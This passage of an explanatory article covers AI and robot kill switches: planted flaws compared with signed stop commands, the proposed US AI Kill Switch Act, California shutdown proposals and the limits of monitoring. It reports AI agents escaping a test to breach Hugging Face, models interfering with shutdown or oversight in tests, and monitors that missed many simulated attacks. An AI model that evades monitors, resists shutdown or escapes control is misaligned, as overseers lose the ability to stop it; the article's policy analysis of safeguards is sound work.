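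The saboteur could search for the motor command instead of counting lines. That would still work after this update, but not after one that renamed the function. Either way, someone would have to test the plan again after every release. A hard-wired stop also needs new checks if an update changes the robot's maximum speed or load, but the update doesn't alter the stop's wiring.

### A flaw planted in advance

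The difference between sabotage and a designed stop is less clear if the maker prepares the sabotage. A maker could, for example, leave a deliberate bug in a robot's software so that one unusual message crashes the program that drives the motors. Nobody would have to find the right line of code to corrupt in an emergency or get an altered program past the signature check, because the signed release would already contain the bug.

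A flaw that lets a message crash the robot can serve as a safeguard if the maker documents it, accepts the message only with a valid signature, confirms that the crash leaves the robot in a safe state and repeats that test for every release. The flaw is then a kill switch, though a planned stop would be gentler than a crash.

A flaw that the maker keeps secret is a weakness that others may find, much like the red-mug trigger in Zhao and colleagues' simulations. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding it each year, they have about a 41% chance of finding it within five years, and one discovery would expose every robot with the same software.

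The best argument for secrecy is that a thief or a hostile AI system can't remove a flaw it doesn't know about. This may work for a while against an opponent who can't inspect the program, but it is weaker against an AI system that runs on the robot and can read the code. Secrecy also makes the flaw harder to maintain. A developer who hasn't been told about it may fix it as an ordinary bug, or a routine check on the length of incoming messages may remove it by accident. The maker might find out only when the robot fails to stop.

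With a signed stop command, makers have to keep only the signing key secret. Everyone can know that the switch exists and how it works, so independent engineers can test it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

For large AI models without a body, lawmakers have started to write stops into proposed laws. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It doesn't propose damaging anything. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security issue rules, within 90 days of the bill becoming law, that require certain companies to keep the technical ability to:

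- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It covers a system only if the company also offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A robot that runs a smaller model on board would not be covered, but one that gets its plans from a large hosted model could stop receiving them if the government ordered a shutdown.

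When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider a graduated approach. A company might first slow the model or disable one capability, then suspend the model, and shut it down only if the danger justified it. The company might also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

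The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

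The company would have to carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the government no central button and no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request to reconsider would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders.

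The bill leaves out a lot compared with IEC 61508. It sets no maximum failure rate, no time limit for a shutdown to take effect and no schedule of tests. The government would verify a shutdown after ordering one, and the technical standards the bill calls for would be voluntary. The secretary's rules might fill some of these gaps. Otherwise, a company could claim to have a working switch that it had never tried on a system in full use.

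The bill may also miss the kind of case that prompted it. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says in its press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the bill addresses the problems the incident caused. But the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events during structured testing, and its duties apply to systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company, but the bill's text doesn't settle this.

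On 26 November 2026 the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

California may go further on testing. Recommendations the Governor announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent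 bodies would test the procedures periodically. These are proposals for legislation, and state lawmakers were not due to return until 7 December.

### Where designed stops fall short

A designed stop can also fail, and the hardest case is a system that has spread beyond its developer's control. Al Bayan reports that the California document acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable.

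One option is to build the stop into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Withholding the licence would stop whatever was running on the chip, wherever it was. The think tank says that existing versions would need stronger protection against determined attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had the technology. Chips already in use without it would keep working.

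A stop also does nothing until a person or monitoring system triggers it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. Making a pause the default is sensible, and the company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Thirty minutes would still be far too long for a robot, which could cover 2.7 km in that time at walking pace. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

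Detecting misbehaviour may be a bigger problem than the switch itself. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its AI model never caught half of 40 simulated attacks, each repeated in ten trials, and caught only 8 every time. The other 12 must have been caught in some trials but not all, so the average detection rate was between 23% and 47%. The attacks were designed for the test, and ordinary misbehaviour might be easier to spot. But against attacks like these, even a shutdown that never failed would be used less than half the time.

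Sabotage also depends on somebody noticing the danger in time, and it usually takes longer to carry out.

People can misuse a switch, too. A competitor or blackmailer who gained control of a remote stop could halt a whole fleet of robots, and a government could shut down a company's model for political reasons. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that appealed immediately might wait five days for the secretary's answer with its system switched off. Suspending the order during an appeal would protect companies better, but it would also let a dangerous system keep running. An emergency button on the robot is harder to misuse because a person has to be close enough to press it.

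Frequent false alarms cost money because they halt the machine, and workers may be tempted to bypass the stop. Designers therefore can't simply make it as sensitive as possible.

A supporter of the bill, quoted by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, says some advanced models have also interfered with oversight or shutdown in controlled tests. This is a reason to put the stop where the model can't reach it, such as in a separate controller or the power supply.
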